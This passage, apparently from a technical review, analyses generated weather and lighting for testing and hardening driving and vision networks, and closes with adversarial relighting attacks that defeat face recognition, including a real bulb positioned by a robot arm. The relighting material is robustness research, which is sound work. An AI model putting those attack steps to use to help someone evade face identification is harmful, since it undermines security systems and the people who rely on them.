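|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs in snow | 52.0 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 72.3 |
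| Traffic signs in rain | 62.6 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 75.3 |
| Traffic signs in haze | 57.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 74.6 |
| German traffic signs, brighter | 40.3 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| House numbers, brighter | 30.5 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 52.2 |

In snow, training on generated weather added more than 20 points, but choosing the worst weather added nothing. The gradient method was much better on the brighter German signs and much worse on the brighter house numbers. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling generally did better in their experiments, the opposite of what researchers find with pixel noise. In another test, on house numbers, raising the number of draws in MRT from 1 to 20 increased accuracy only from 81.2% to 83.2%.

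In a harder test, Robey and colleagues examined whether training on mild snow can prepare a classifier for heavy snow. They used the traffic-sign dataset CURE-TSR, which grades snow from level 0 (none) to level 5. They trained MUNIT to turn level 0 into level 2, trained a classifier with MRT, and tested it on level 5. It got 70.7% right. An ordinary classifier got 60.9%, even though it had trained on labelled level-2 images, which the MRT classifier never saw. At level 3 the two were nearly equal, at 88.0% and 86.5%.

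The quality of the generator matters. Robey and colleagues saved copies of one MUNIT model at different stages of training and used each to train a classifier. The earliest copy produced random noise and gave almost no benefit, while later copies gave progressively more. This makes it less likely that any large disturbance to the images would have helped as much.

Some of the paper's largest gains are harder to interpret. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial weather and other effects, MDA raised accuracy on brightened images from 26.9% to 53.0%. MUNIT had learned the effect from other images in the same set, so the classifier trained on an imitation of the effect it was later tested on. A rival method, AugMix, scored 0.56% on this test. Guessing among 50 classes would give 2%, so something probably went wrong with that comparison.

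*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) devotes a chapter to model-based training. The approach has changed little, and the chapter again reports gains over ordinary and norm-bounded training in haze, snow and changed lighting.

### A learned set of lights and its certificate

MUNIT learns from unpaired images, so it has to infer which differences between two collections are due to the weather. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, avoided this problem by using a dataset of about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions.

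They trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a model that takes one photograph x and a latent code z and produces the scene in new light, g(z, x). The learned perturbation set is everything it can produce from codes up to a certain length:

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

This defines "the same room in other light" as a set that existing attack and defence methods can search. The limit ε works like the limit on pixel changes in an ordinary attack, but it applies to the 256 numbers in z.

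A set like this is useful only if it contains the real lighting changes. To check this, Wong and Kolter take a real photograph of the scene in different light and find the closest image in S(x). On test scenes, the mean squared error between the two was 0.006, so the match is close but not exact. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical error of about 0.08, or 20 levels on a 0-to-255 scale.

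They then trained networks to label each pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. The first column of results below uses real lighting changes, and the second uses the worst light a gradient search could find at ε = 17, the full size of the set.

| Training | Pixels correct, real lighting | Pixels correct, worst generated lighting |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed light | 37.2% | 14.9% |
| Real photographs in all lights | 45.2% | 27.1% |
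| Random generated lights | 41.5% | 24.7% |
| Worst generated lights | 41.7% | 35.4% |

Training on the worst lights clearly helped against them, but the network trained on real photographs did best in real lighting. This fits fairly well with the results of Robey and colleagues, who found that random sampling was usually enough when they tested on ordinary images of the new condition. Searching during training seems most useful when the test images are also chosen by a search.

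At the full radius, the search began to add dark shadows to parts of the scene to make the network fail. If a shadow hides an object completely, no one can name its material from the picture, so the test is no longer valid.

An attack that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because a better attack might succeed. Wong and Kolter therefore also tried to certify their networks with randomized smoothing. The method adds random noise to the latent code many times, runs the network on each resulting image and takes a vote. If a large enough majority agrees, a theorem guarantees that the vote will not change for any code within a radius

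r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the amount of noise, p is a cautious estimate of the majority's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For lighting they used σ = 6.90. A radius of 7.35 therefore needs a p of about 86%, since Φ⁻¹(0.86) is roughly 1.08.

The certified network labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly in real lighting. For 12.4% of pixels, the correct label was also guaranteed within a radius of 7.35, which includes half of the lighting changes in the validation data. Wong and Kolter describe this as certifying robustness to 50% of lighting perturbations, which could easily be misread as a much stronger result, since the guarantee holds for only 12.4% of pixels.

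The guarantee is statistical and applies to the vote, not to a single run of the network. In a related experiment with image corruptions, Wong and Kolter set the chance of a wrong certificate at 0.1% per image.

More importantly, the guarantee covers only images from the generator, not photographs. Even when S(x) contains a close match to a photograph of a real lighting change, the two differ slightly, and the theorem doesn't rule out a different answer on the photograph.

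### Certifying a line through the latent space

Other researchers have tried to replace the statistical guarantee with an exact one. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) offered both kinds for images along a path between two latent codes. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, extended exact certification to weather filters and changes of artistic style with a framework called GCert. They want to establish that

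f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ that the edit can produce up to a chosen strength

where f is the network and x′ is an edited version of the image x.

A certifier is sound if it never approves a network that breaks this rule. It is complete if it also approves every network that follows the rule. Most existing certifiers are sound but incomplete. They enclose the edited images in a larger, simpler set and check that set instead, so they may reject a network because of an image the edit could never produce.

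GCert avoids the larger set by arranging the latent space so that each edit has its own direction. This requires independence, meaning that adding rain does not also change the road, and continuity, meaning that a small move in the latent space produces a small change in the image. All the versions of an image from dry to very rainy then lie on one line segment in the latent space.

A segment is much easier to check than a 256-dimensional ball. If the generator and the network use only piecewise-linear operations, they turn the segment into a chain of straight pieces, and a program can check each piece exactly. Yuan and colleagues report that their approach reduces the complexity of complete certification from exponential to polynomial, and they apply it to image classification, face recognition and driving.

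The claim is narrower, though, because a certificate for one segment covers only one way of getting rainier, from dry to a chosen maximum. It does not cover rain with a different sky or a different pattern of reflections unless someone certifies those directions too. "Complete" likewise refers only to the images on the segment, not to all the rain a car might meet.

### Weather that is missing and weather that nobody has seen

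A generator can leave out real weather or produce weather that does not exist. If a kind of rain is missing, a test will overlook the failures it causes, and a certificate may give false confidence. Impossible rain causes false alarms in a test but is less harmful in a certificate, where it only makes the requirement stricter than necessary.

Weather missing from the training videos is a serious concern for TACTIC. Li and colleagues cite only five driving videos for the five conditions, among them the Greenville snow drive and the hour of rain on a car roof that DeepRoad had used. MUNIT can recombine and exaggerate what it learned from that hour, but there is little reason to expect it to generate effects absent from the video, such as the spray behind a lorry.

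Impossible weather becomes more likely as a style code moves away from the codes used in training. MUNIT draws its training codes from a standard normal distribution, and the discriminator evaluates only the images those codes produce. Robey and colleagues used codes of eight numbers for traffic signs. At that size, a typical code has a length of about 2.8, and fewer than one in 50,000 is longer than 6. The decoder will still produce an image for a code of length 6 or 10, but it has had almost no training on codes that long.

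TACTIC's score does not penalize a style code for drifting that far. Evolution found 4,304 severe errors at night, while random search found 9. Dangerous night conditions may be too rare for random search to find often, or evolution may have left the region where MUNIT's images can be trusted. The lengths of the style codes that evolution selected would help distinguish these explanations.

Robey and colleagues keep each number in the style code between −1 and 1. If their model used MUNIT's usual distribution, only about 5% of eight-number codes fall inside that range. Their "worst" weather may therefore be fairly ordinary, which could partly explain why searching for it added so little. They also acknowledge that a learned model may not reflect natural conditions accurately.

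Wong and Kolter could measure how much their generator left out because they had photographs of each scene under different lighting. TACTIC has no matching photographs, so testers cannot run the same check on the weather it generates.

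## Diffusion models and world models in driving tests

TACTIC could only imitate weather from its five training videos, and it tested the results on stored frames. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, tried to overcome both limits. They used ready-made diffusion models, so a tester can request a dust storm in words without footage of one. They then showed the edited images to networks driving a car in a simulator, where a bad decision could take the car off the road.

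### Three ways to edit a frame

Instruction editing uses InstructPix2Pix, a model that takes a picture and a command such as "change season to autumn" and redraws the whole picture. The tester separately sets how closely the output follows the picture and the command. Too much weight on the command can distort the shape of the road in the image, and too much on the picture leaves the scene almost unedited.

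Inpainting uses Stable Diffusion to repaint everything except the road. The simulator identifies the road pixels exactly, so the model can leave them unchanged. This preserves the road's shape but also its lighting, so the road in an inpainted night scene looks just as it did by day.

Inpainting with refinement is meant to fix that mismatch. It adds noise to the inpainted image at a 50% level, then denoises it with a ControlNet that follows the edges in the original frame. This can match the road to the new lighting, but it can also change the road's shape.

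### Checking that the road has survived

Baresi and colleagues check each edit with a segmentation network, which labels every pixel as road or background. They compare the edited frame's road mask with the original's, using a similarity score called OC-TSS that runs from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). They discard any frame that scores below 0.9, a threshold they chose after scoring 150 simulator images of straight roads, left turns and right turns against each other.

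The check discarded about 48% of the instruction edits, 12% of the refined images and under 1% of the inpainted ones. The inpainting figure was bound to be low because that method copies the road from the original.

To test whether the check agreed with human judgment, Baresi and colleagues showed participants 108 pairs of original and edited images, half of which the check had accepted. They asked whether the road had the same shape and direction in both images. At least two-thirds of the participants gave the same answer for 87 pairs. Of these, the check had wrongly accepted 3 and wrongly rejected 16.

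The reported rate of wrongly accepted images is 3%, or 3 of all 87 pairs. A tester would care more about the rate among the 51 pairs that the check accepted, since only those frames reach the car. Of those 51, 6% showed a different road, and each of these frames can cause a false alarm. The same 3 pairs make up 13% of the 23 that people judged invalid.

The mask also records only where the road is, so a false lane marking would pass as long as the segmentation network still labelled those pixels as road.

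### Putting the edited frames in front of a moving car

The diffusion models take 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per frame, and they redraw each frame separately, so the scenery can change drastically between frames. Baresi and colleagues therefore used the diffusion images to train CycleGAN, a fast translation model that, like UNIT, relies on cycle consistency. They trained a separate CycleGAN for each condition and editing strategy, on 2,000 pairs of frames.

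During a test, the simulator renders what the car's camera would see, the CycleGAN edits it, and the segmentation check compares the road in the original and edited frames. The driving network receives the edited frame and chooses a command. The simulator then moves the car with its ordinary physics and renders the next frame from the new position.

This is called closed-loop testing. It lets small steering errors add up, as they did in the simulator tests of Ul Haq and colleagues, whereas in a stored video every frame shows the road from where the human driver put the car. Suppose fog makes a network steer slightly too far left, moving the car 3 cm closer to the edge of the road with every frame. Each steering error might be far below DeepRoad's strictest bound of 10 degrees, but after 40 frames the car is 1.2 metres off course. A network can also make one large error and correct it on the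 next frame, so that the car stays close to its course.

A closed-loop test also does not need DeepRoad's metamorphic relation, because a network that steers differently in the dark can still pass if the car stays in its lane and hits nothing.

### Where the 600 failures came from

Baresi and colleagues tested four lane-keeping networks in the Udacity simulator: DAVE-2, Chauffeur, Epoch and one based on a vision transformer. Each network drove in nine conditions, each made with all three strategies, for a total of 108 runs. The cars left the lane 519 times and had 81 collisions.

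| Strategy | Frames discarded | Diffusion time per frame | Length of a run using diffusion directly | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 48% | 0.89 s | 76.9 min | 411 |
| Inpainting | under 1% | 1.25 s | 53.2 min | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 2.17 s | 74.1 min | 92 |

A run without editing took 15.7 minutes. With the CycleGAN, which takes 12.3 milliseconds per frame, it took 16.0 minutes. These times exclude training, which took over 150 GPU hours for 36 CycleGANs, or about four hours each. By a rough estimate, a CycleGAN saves computing time only if the tester uses it for at least five runs.

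The same networks failed 31 times in the simulator's own weather and times of day. Baresi and colleagues say their method found 20 times as many failures, but part of the difference may come from more driving with edited frames. Each network drove 27 runs with them, and the simulator's built-in set of conditions appears to be much smaller.

More than two-thirds of the failures came from instruction editing, which participants in a second survey rated the least realistic of the three strategies. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that these less realistic images may have misled the networks.

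The study reports no reconstruction baseline, but three of the nine conditions (sunny, summer and afternoon) were close to the networks' training images and can serve as a rough substitute. The 36 runs in these conditions produced 69 failures, or 1.9 per run. If editing alone caused failures at that rate in every run, it would account for about 207 of the 600 failures. Dust storm, forest and night produced 363, or about 10 per run, so the requested condition probably matters too, unless the generator distorts the picture more when it has more to change.

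The retraining experiment is better evidence that the edits are useful. After more training on a mixture of original and edited images, the networks failed 35.2% less often on average in the simulator's own conditions, and up to 81.7% less often in fog. The simulator rendered that fog with its normal graphics, so the networks had not just learned to cope with the flaws of a diffusion model. However, the experiment included no comparison with networks given the same extra training on original images alone.

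Baresi and colleagues also tested a harder system, InterFuser, which drives through city traffic in the CARLA simulator using three cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). It had no collisions or traffic violations with ordinary frames, but it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles with edited ones. The segmentation check also covered vehicles, pedestrians, signs and traffic lights in this test, but a traffic light's mask shows only where the light is, not its colour. A frame could therefore pass the check even if the CycleGAN had washed out a red lamp. Someone would have to look at the frames just before the 25 red-light violations to rule this out.

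### A much weaker edit

*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) also edits driving frames with a diffusion model, but changes them far less. It uses Stable Diffusion XL at a transformation strength of 0.2 and tests a DAVE-2 network. Its digital twin, a simulated copy of a system and its surroundings, is the Udacity simulator.

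The strength setting runs from 0 to 1 and controls how much noise the model adds. At 0.2, on the model's usual noise schedule, the mixture is about 0.87 parts image to 0.5 parts noise. This hides fine texture, such as the grain of the asphalt, but large areas of light and dark remain visible. The model can therefore redraw foliage, roughen a surface or shift the colours a little, but it is unlikely to turn noon into night, cover a grey road with white snow or move the edge of a lane.

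Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique define three metamorphic relations, all of which require the steering to stay nearly the same. One changes the background slightly, another adds snow that partly hides the road, and the third narrows the lane. The last two need larger changes than a strength of 0.2 normally allows, so it is doubtful whether the edits matched their descriptions.

They applied the edits to recorded simulator drives that ended in crashes, and counted how often a broken relation predicted the crash. They did not use the edited frames to drive the car. Out of 196 crashes, a broken relation predicted 137 with the background edit, 141 with the snow edit and 135 with the narrow-lane edit. One would expect such similar results if the three edits looked much alike.

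The snow edit did best, detecting 71.9% of crashes with a precision of 0.662, so about two-thirds of its alarms were correct. The best version of SelfOracle, an earlier crash predictor, detected 55.1% with a precision of 0.371. The comparison is uneven because SelfOracle was scored on 2,848 crash-free cases and the snow edit on only 480, so SelfOracle had many more chances to raise a false alarm.

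The snow edit detected more crashes than SelfOracle, but it also raised false alarms in 15% of its crash-free cases, compared with 6.4% for SelfOracle. If it had kept that 15% rate over 2,848 cases, its precision would have been about 0.25, lower than SelfOracle's.

### What Waymo and NVIDIA have measured

Driving and chip companies have moved from editing single frames to using world models, which generate video of a scene as it unfolds. The clearest measurement of the weather in such videos comes from Waymo's *Drive&Gen*. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a video model that takes a road map, the positions of other vehicles, the weather and the angle of the sun as input. They gave its videos to a planner, a network that predicts the car's path, and measured the average distance between the predicted path and the car's actual path.

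| Video shown to the planner | Error over 5 seconds |
|---|---|
| Real | 0.755 |
| Generated, same weather and time as the real video | 0.859 |
| Generated, rain | 0.874 |
| Generated, midnight | 0.876 |

Generating the video without changing the weather raised the error by 0.105, more than seven times the additional 0.014 from adding rain.

The generated rain may also have been too mild. On real rainy footage, the planner's error was 0.854, about 0.1 higher than its average over all real footage. Real rain may change the traffic as well as the view, so this increase is not directly comparable with the one from generated rain, but the difference between them is large. On real footage from the middle of the night, the error was below average, at 0.737, and the *Drive&Gen* paper suggests that quieter roads make planning easier. This is a good argument for using generated weather, because a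 model can change the light and keep the traffic the same.

The videos were only 128 × 128 pixels, and the test was not closed-loop because the planner's decisions did not affect what it saw next. Training on generated and then real footage lowered the error in real rain slightly, from 0.848 to 0.838, compared with the same number of extra training steps on real footage alone.

NVIDIA has also tested whether generated weather improves training. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite video captions for rain, snow, fog and different times of day, then generated new videos with the same road layout. They trained a lane detector with and without these videos and tested it on real footage. With 2,000 real training clips, adding the videos raised its F1 score (which falls with both missed lanes and false detections) from 0.458 to 0.506 in rain and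 from 0.524 to 0.572 in fog. Ordinary image filters, similar to DeepTest's, gave about half that improvement. With 20,000 real clips, the gain in fog shrank to 2.4%.

These results show that a network can learn something about real weather from generated weather. Testers also need to know whether a system that fails in generated rain would fail in real rain, which the results do not establish.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model for closed-loop tests. A driving system sends its action to a separate simulator, which updates the positions of the car and traffic. OmniDreams then draws the next camera frames. NVIDIA compared it with NuRec, which reconstructs scenes from real recordings, by running four driving systems through 501 scenes in each. The four systems ranked in the same order in both.

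That ranking was probably fairly easy to reproduce, because three of the four entries were the same driving system with four cameras, two cameras and one. The comparison also did not test any change in weather. NVIDIA shows videos of night and snow versions of a scene, but gives no failure rates for them.

Waymo (2026) announced a simulator called the Waymo World Model in February. Engineers can use text to change the time of day from dawn to night or the weather from sunny to foggy, rainy or snowy. Waymo calls its simulations highly realistic, but the announcement includes no test results, such as error rates or a comparison with real drives in the same weather.

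NVIDIA says that CARLA will integrate Cosmos Transfer, NVIDIA's video-editing model, so that users can change the weather with prompts. Washabaugh and Schwarzberg, in *Foretellix Expands Data Automation Toolchain for AI-Powered AV Development*, describe a similar addition to a commercial testing tool.

### Keeping frames and cameras consistent

A closed-loop test feeds a car thousands of consecutive frames, so a parked van that disappears between two of them could trigger a false failure. Baresi and colleagues' CycleGAN doesn't use earlier frames. Its output stays fairly steady because it learned only one condition and similar inputs tend to give similar outputs, but nothing keeps a tree it adds from changing shape as the car approaches. OmniDreams stores information about earlier frames and uses it to generate the next ones. NVIDIA reports drives of several minutes "without obvious visual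 collapse", which describes how the videos look and is not a measurement.

Keeping edits consistent is harder with several cameras. Baresi and colleagues applied the same CycleGAN to all three of InterFuser's camera views, which gives the views a similar style but does not ensure that a cloud in the front view continues into the left one. OmniDreams shares information between the camera views as it generates them, and Ren and colleagues use a similar method to generate the side and rear views from the front view.

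One result suggests the extra views are less useful than the front one. When Ren and colleagues trained a front-camera vehicle detector on equal numbers of real and generated clips, its score rose from 0.299 to 0.337. With all six cameras, the score rose only from 0.333 to 0.335. Mismatched views could explain the difference, but the six-camera clips were also less than half as long.

Lidar data can also be inconsistent with the camera images. In the InterFuser test, the cameras showed a dust storm while the lidar still measured clear air. Ren and colleagues point out that real rain reduces the number of lidar returns, and their model can generate lidar data with this effect. Waymo's model also generates lidar data along with the camera images.

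### Whether a prompt counts as coverage

Safety standards expect developers to test an automated car across its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is meant to drive. Baresi and colleagues present text prompts as a way to cover more of these conditions, and list 52 that they could add to a simulator. If a regulator accepted that reasoning, a developer could count fog as covered after adding it to the simulator with a text prompt.

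One objection is that the model may not follow the prompt. In the NVIDIA tutorial *Cosmos Transfer Weather Augmentation for Intelligent Transportation System (ITS) Images*, Entezari, Verma and colleagues asked for a rainy night while using all four of the model's controls for preserving the original scene. The picture did not turn properly dark until they switched off the controls for edges and overall appearance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Domain Adaptation Gallery*, Wagwani, Matveiev and colleagues (2025) likewise set the edge control to between 0.1 and 0.15 in all their examples of rain, snow and night. Loosening these controls makes the weather more convincing but also gives the model more freedom to alter the lane markings.

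Another objection is that weather affects more than the camera. Baresi and colleagues left out snow and rain because these change the road's grip, so the correct steering might change too. But they kept winter, and a diffusion model prompted for winter may well add snow. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique instead require the steering to stay nearly the same in snow. Their rule is reasonable for testing whether the network can still see the road, but it can't show whether the car would keep its grip on a snowy bend. Baresi and colleagues' simulator can't show this either, because editing the frames leaves the physics of a dry road unchanged.

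A prompt also gives little information about the severity of the weather. "Foggy" could mean a visibility of 50 metres or 500, and a car that handles one may fail in the other. *Drive&Gen* addresses a similar problem with daylight by replacing clock time with the sun's height and direction, since six in the evening can be bright in June and dark in December. This also lowered the planner's error on generated video from 0.874 to 0.859. Visibility in metres could specify fog in the same way, but neither Baresi and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues report it for their foggy images.

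## Relighting faces to defeat face recognition

An attack on face recognition can set the direction and strength of the light, which a text prompt such as "night" doesn't specify. It does this by describing the light with nine spherical-harmonic coefficients and searching for the values that make a person hardest to recognize.

Liu, Tao and colleagues had earlier tried a similar search on everyday objects. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018), they put 3D models under virtual light and adjusted the light until an image classifier misclassified the object.

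### Adversarial light in a renderer

A renderer computes an image from a 3D shape, its surface colours and the light. The one that Liu and colleagues built also computes how each pixel would change if a light coefficient changed slightly. Each step of their search is

new U = U − γ · (∂C/∂I) · (∂I/∂U)

U is the list of light coefficients, I is the image, γ is the step size, and C is a loss that falls as the classifier loses confidence in the right answer. The derivative of C with respect to I comes from the classifier, and the derivative of I with respect to U comes from the renderer. Their product gives the change in the light that lowers C fastest. No pixel can change independently, because changing the light affects every surface that faces the same way.

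The search usually took fewer than ten steps, or a few seconds. In one example, a classifier's top label was "T-shirt" with 86% confidence. Under the adversarial light, its top label was "miniskirt" at 28%, followed by "T-shirt" at 21%.

These lights used 49 coefficients for each colour channel. Liu and colleagues also tried a standard daylight model with only three parameters, which set the haziness of the air and the two angles of the sun. They still found lights that fooled the classifier, but with more difficulty. The daylight search is more physically plausible, since each setting corresponds to a sun position and a sky that could occur.

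They then tested whether training on the adversarial images could help a classifier recognize objects in real photographs. They added 100 rendered images to a small classifier's training data and tested it on photographs of oranges lit by patterns from a projector. Without the extra images, the classifier recognized 4.6% of the oranges. Adding 100 images rendered under random light raised that to 40.4%, and adding 100 rendered under adversarial light raised it to 65.8%.

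The search therefore added 25 points, whereas Robey, Hassani and Pappas found that searching for the worst weather added little to training. However, every test photograph showed an orange, so a network that had become more likely to output "orange" in odd light would also have scored higher.

The renderer's simplifications matter more for a face than for a T-shirt. It models every surface as matte, omits cast shadows, and does not simulate light passing below a surface. Liu and colleagues note that this last omission makes milk and human skin hard to render.

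### Relighting a photograph without knowing the skin

An attacker who has only a photograph knows neither the exact shape of the face nor its reflectance. Zhang and colleagues (a different group from DeepRoad's) estimate the shape, and avoid the need for reflectance with quotient relighting, the division described earlier in which the reflectance cancels:

new I = I × f(N, new L) / f(N, L)

Here is an invented example that uses only the uniform light and the three gradients. It leaves out the five finer patterns and the formula's constants, which are close to 1 for these four terms. The original light has a uniform strength of 0.6 and is brighter from the camera's side:

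old shading = 0.6 + 0.3 × (how far the surface faces the camera)

The attacker lowers the up-down coefficient from 0 to −0.4, which makes the light stronger from below:

new shading = old shading − 0.4 × (how far the surface faces up)

| Point on the face | Normal (right, up, towards camera) | Old shading | New shading | Ratio | Old pixel | New pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 168 | 120 |
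| Eyebrow | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 42 | 30 |
| Cheek | (0, 0, 1) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 180 | 180 |
| Under the chin | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | 0.78 | 1.10 | 1.41 | 156 | 220 |

The forehead and eyebrow have the same surface normal, so they have the same ratio. The eyebrow stays a quarter as bright as the skin around it, although the calculation never used the reflectance of either. Quotient relighting preserves markings like this and changes only the broad pattern of light and shade.

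### Ten signed steps

A face recognition network φ turns a photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that should point in nearly the same direction for any two photographs of one person. Systems usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A system accepts two photographs as the same person if their similarity exceeds a threshold.

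Zhang and colleagues look for

the L′ that minimizes cos( φ(I relit with L′), φ(I) ), with no coefficient of L′ more than ε from its original value

The search compares the relit photograph with the original, so it doesn't need a second picture of the person. The budget ε limits how much the lighting can change, but not how much the pixel values can change. In the example above, changing one coefficient by 0.4 brightened the chin by 64 levels.

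Each of the ten steps is

L′ ← L′ − (ε/10) · sign(gradient of the similarity)

Using only the sign of the gradient discards its size, so each step moves every coefficient up or down by the same amount, which is 0.08 at ε = 0.8. A coefficient that moves in the same direction ten times ends exactly at its limit, while one that keeps reversing ends near its starting value.

(The start is slightly awkward. The two images are identical there, so the similarity is at its maximum and the true gradient is zero. In practice, rounding errors may choose the first direction, because the sign rule turns even a tiny gradient into a full step.)

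Lighting within the budget can still be physically impossible. In the invented example, ε = 0.8 would allow the uniform coefficient to fall from 0.6 to −0.2, which would mean negative light on average.

### How much the search adds

For each person, Zhang and colleagues took 16 photographs, relit eight and kept the other eight as references. They compared every relit photograph with every reference and reported the AUC, which is the chance that a random pair showing the same person has a higher similarity than a random pair showing different people. The AUC is 1 for perfect recognition and 0.5 for guessing.

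The results below are for FaceNet, a widely used recognition network, on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. BRISQUE scores image quality automatically, without comparing the image to an original, and a higher score means worse quality.

| ε | AUC, random light | AUC, optimized light | BRISQUE, random light | BRISQUE, optimized light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original photographs) | 0.9965 | 0.9965 | 33.48 | 33.48 |
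| 0.1 | 0.9962 | 0.9946 | 33.44 | 33.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.9953 | 0.9841 | 33.40 | 34.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.9928 | 0.8952 | 34.24 | 39.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.9506 | 0.7245 | 38.10 | 44.68 |

With the original photographs, a pair showing two different people scored higher than a pair showing the same person about 0.35% of the time. At ε = 0.8, this rose to 5% in random light and 28% in optimized light, so optimizing the light caused most of the increase. Results were similar on a second dataset, VGGFace2, where FaceNet's AUC fell from 0.9736 to 0.9116 in random light and 0.6789 in optimized light.

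However, the comparison favours the search, which gets ten guided steps per photograph while random light gets one draw. The random changes are also smaller, because a coefficient drawn evenly between −0.8 and 0.8 is on average 0.4 from zero, while the search can push every coefficient to its limit.

It is fairer to compare random light at ε = 0.8 with optimized light at ε = 0.4, where no coefficient can change by more than 0.4. Optimized light still lowers the AUC by 0.10, compared with 0.05 for random light, and the BRISQUE scores are close, at 39.87 and 38.10. So the search finds lighting changes that lower the AUC more for their size.

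It is also unclear how Zhang and colleagues rendered the random lighting. They describe the method with the quotient formula, but in describing the experiments they name DPR, a neural network for relighting portraits. If DPR made the random images, part of the gap could come from differences between the two renderers. Neither renderer could have hurt recognition much by itself when the light barely changed, since the AUC at ε = 0.1 is almost the same as on the original photographs. The results at ε = 0.1 are therefore a rough baseline for the effect of reconstruction, although errors in the estimated shape would matter more at larger ε.

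BRISQUE is weak evidence of realism. The untouched photographs in VGGFace2 score 41.70, which is worse than the CelebA photographs under optimized light at ε = 0.4, so the score evidently depends on much besides lighting. Zhang and colleagues did not ask people whether the relit faces looked natural, nor did they test validity by asking whether people could still recognize the faces.

### Predicting the worst light in one step

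The search has to run again for every photograph. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues trained a network called ARNet to predict a harmful light directly. It has three modules:

- LPreNet estimates the original light and encodes the face and the light separately.
- AdvLNet turns the encoded light into an adversarial one.
- LRenNet draws the face in the new light.

LPreNet and LRenNet together form an ordinary relighting network with the same design as DPR. Zhang and colleagues trained this pair first, on examples where they knew both the target light and the correct relit image. They then froze both modules and trained only AdvLNet, using the loss

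cos( φ(new I), φ(I) ) + average absolute pixel change

The first term rewards a face that FaceNet no longer recognizes. The second replaces the budget ε and discourages large changes to the picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, lowering the similarity by 0.1 improves the objective only if pixels change by less than 0.1 on average, or about 25 levels on the 0-to-255 scale.

The "static" form of AdvLNet takes only the encoded light as input. The "dynamic" form adds a layer whose weights depend on the encoded face, so two people in the same light can receive different adversarial lights. On CelebA the two forms performed nearly the same, with an AUC of 0.9631 for the static form and 0.9633 for the dynamic one. On VGGFace2 the dynamic form was the stronger attack, lowering the AUC to 0.9156, compared with 0.9319 for the static form.

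These results fall between those of the ten-step search at ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.4. Zhang and colleagues observe that the search tends to produce light from one clear direction, while ARNet produces more complicated patterns. That would make ARNet's lights harder to reproduce with a lamp.

### Transfer to other recognizers

Zhang and colleagues also tested two other recognition networks, ArcFace and CosFace, on the images made to fool FaceNet. The table shows each network's AUC on CelebA.

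| Light | FaceNet | ArcFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9965 | 0.9459 | 0.9613 |
| Random, ε = 0.8 | 0.9506 | 0.8769 | 0.8842 |
| Optimized, ε = 0.4 | 0.8952 | 0.8394 | 0.8486 |
| Optimized, ε = 0.8 | 0.7245 | 0.7300 | 0.7328 |
| ARNet, dynamic | 0.9633 | 0.8527 | 0.8668 |

At ε = 0.4, the search lowered the AUC by 0.10 on FaceNet and by 0.11 on each of the other networks. An attack on one network is usually weaker against another, so this attack transferred well, probably because nine coefficients leave little room to exploit the quirks of a single network.

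The ARNet row is stranger because its images lowered the AUC by 0.03 on FaceNet, which guided its training, but by 0.09 on ArcFace and CosFace, which did not. Random light also did more harm to these two networks. They may handle redrawn or unusual faces badly, in which case some of the "transfer" has little to do with the search. Passing photographs through LRenNet with their original light would be a useful check, because LRenNet redraws the whole face.

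ArcFace's low score on the original photographs is another reason for caution. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists accuracies of 99.5% for ArcFace and 99.2% for FaceNet on a standard test. The datasets differ, but ArcFace should not trail FaceNet by as much as it does here. The versions used or the preparation of the photographs may have favoured FaceNet.

### Light from below

To find out which directions of light matter most, Zhang and colleagues drew the original light and the adversarial light on two spheres and marked the point where the two differed most. They repeated this for many faces and counted the points in each region.

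At ε = 0.1 and 0.2, the points clustered in four places around the centre of the sphere. At 0.4 and 0.8, FaceNet was most sensitive to light from below. A plausible explanation is that the sun and ceiling lamps light most faces from above, so a recognition network is trained on few faces lit from below.

The method is slightly ambiguous because it uses the absolute difference between the spheres. A point at the bottom means that the light from below changed a lot, but it could have become stronger or weaker. If the original light came mostly from above, though, there was more room to add light from below than to remove it.

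### A bulb on a robot arm

The experiments so far used only stored images. To test whether a real lamp could reproduce the attack, Zhang and colleagues photographed a volunteer under natural light and ran the ten-step search on the photograph. They then used a robot arm to move a bulb until the light on the volunteer's face resembled the search's result.

To guide the arm, the system continuously estimates the current light from the camera image and draws it on a sphere, next to a sphere in the target light. The brightest spot shows the bulb's direction, and the size of the bright region shows its distance. The arm moves the bulb in small steps until the spheres match, and then the camera takes the final photograph.

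| Photograph | Similarity to a reference photograph |
|---|---|
| Original light | 0.7099 |
| Adversarial light, digital | 0.3107 |
| Adversarial light, real bulb | 0.5896 |

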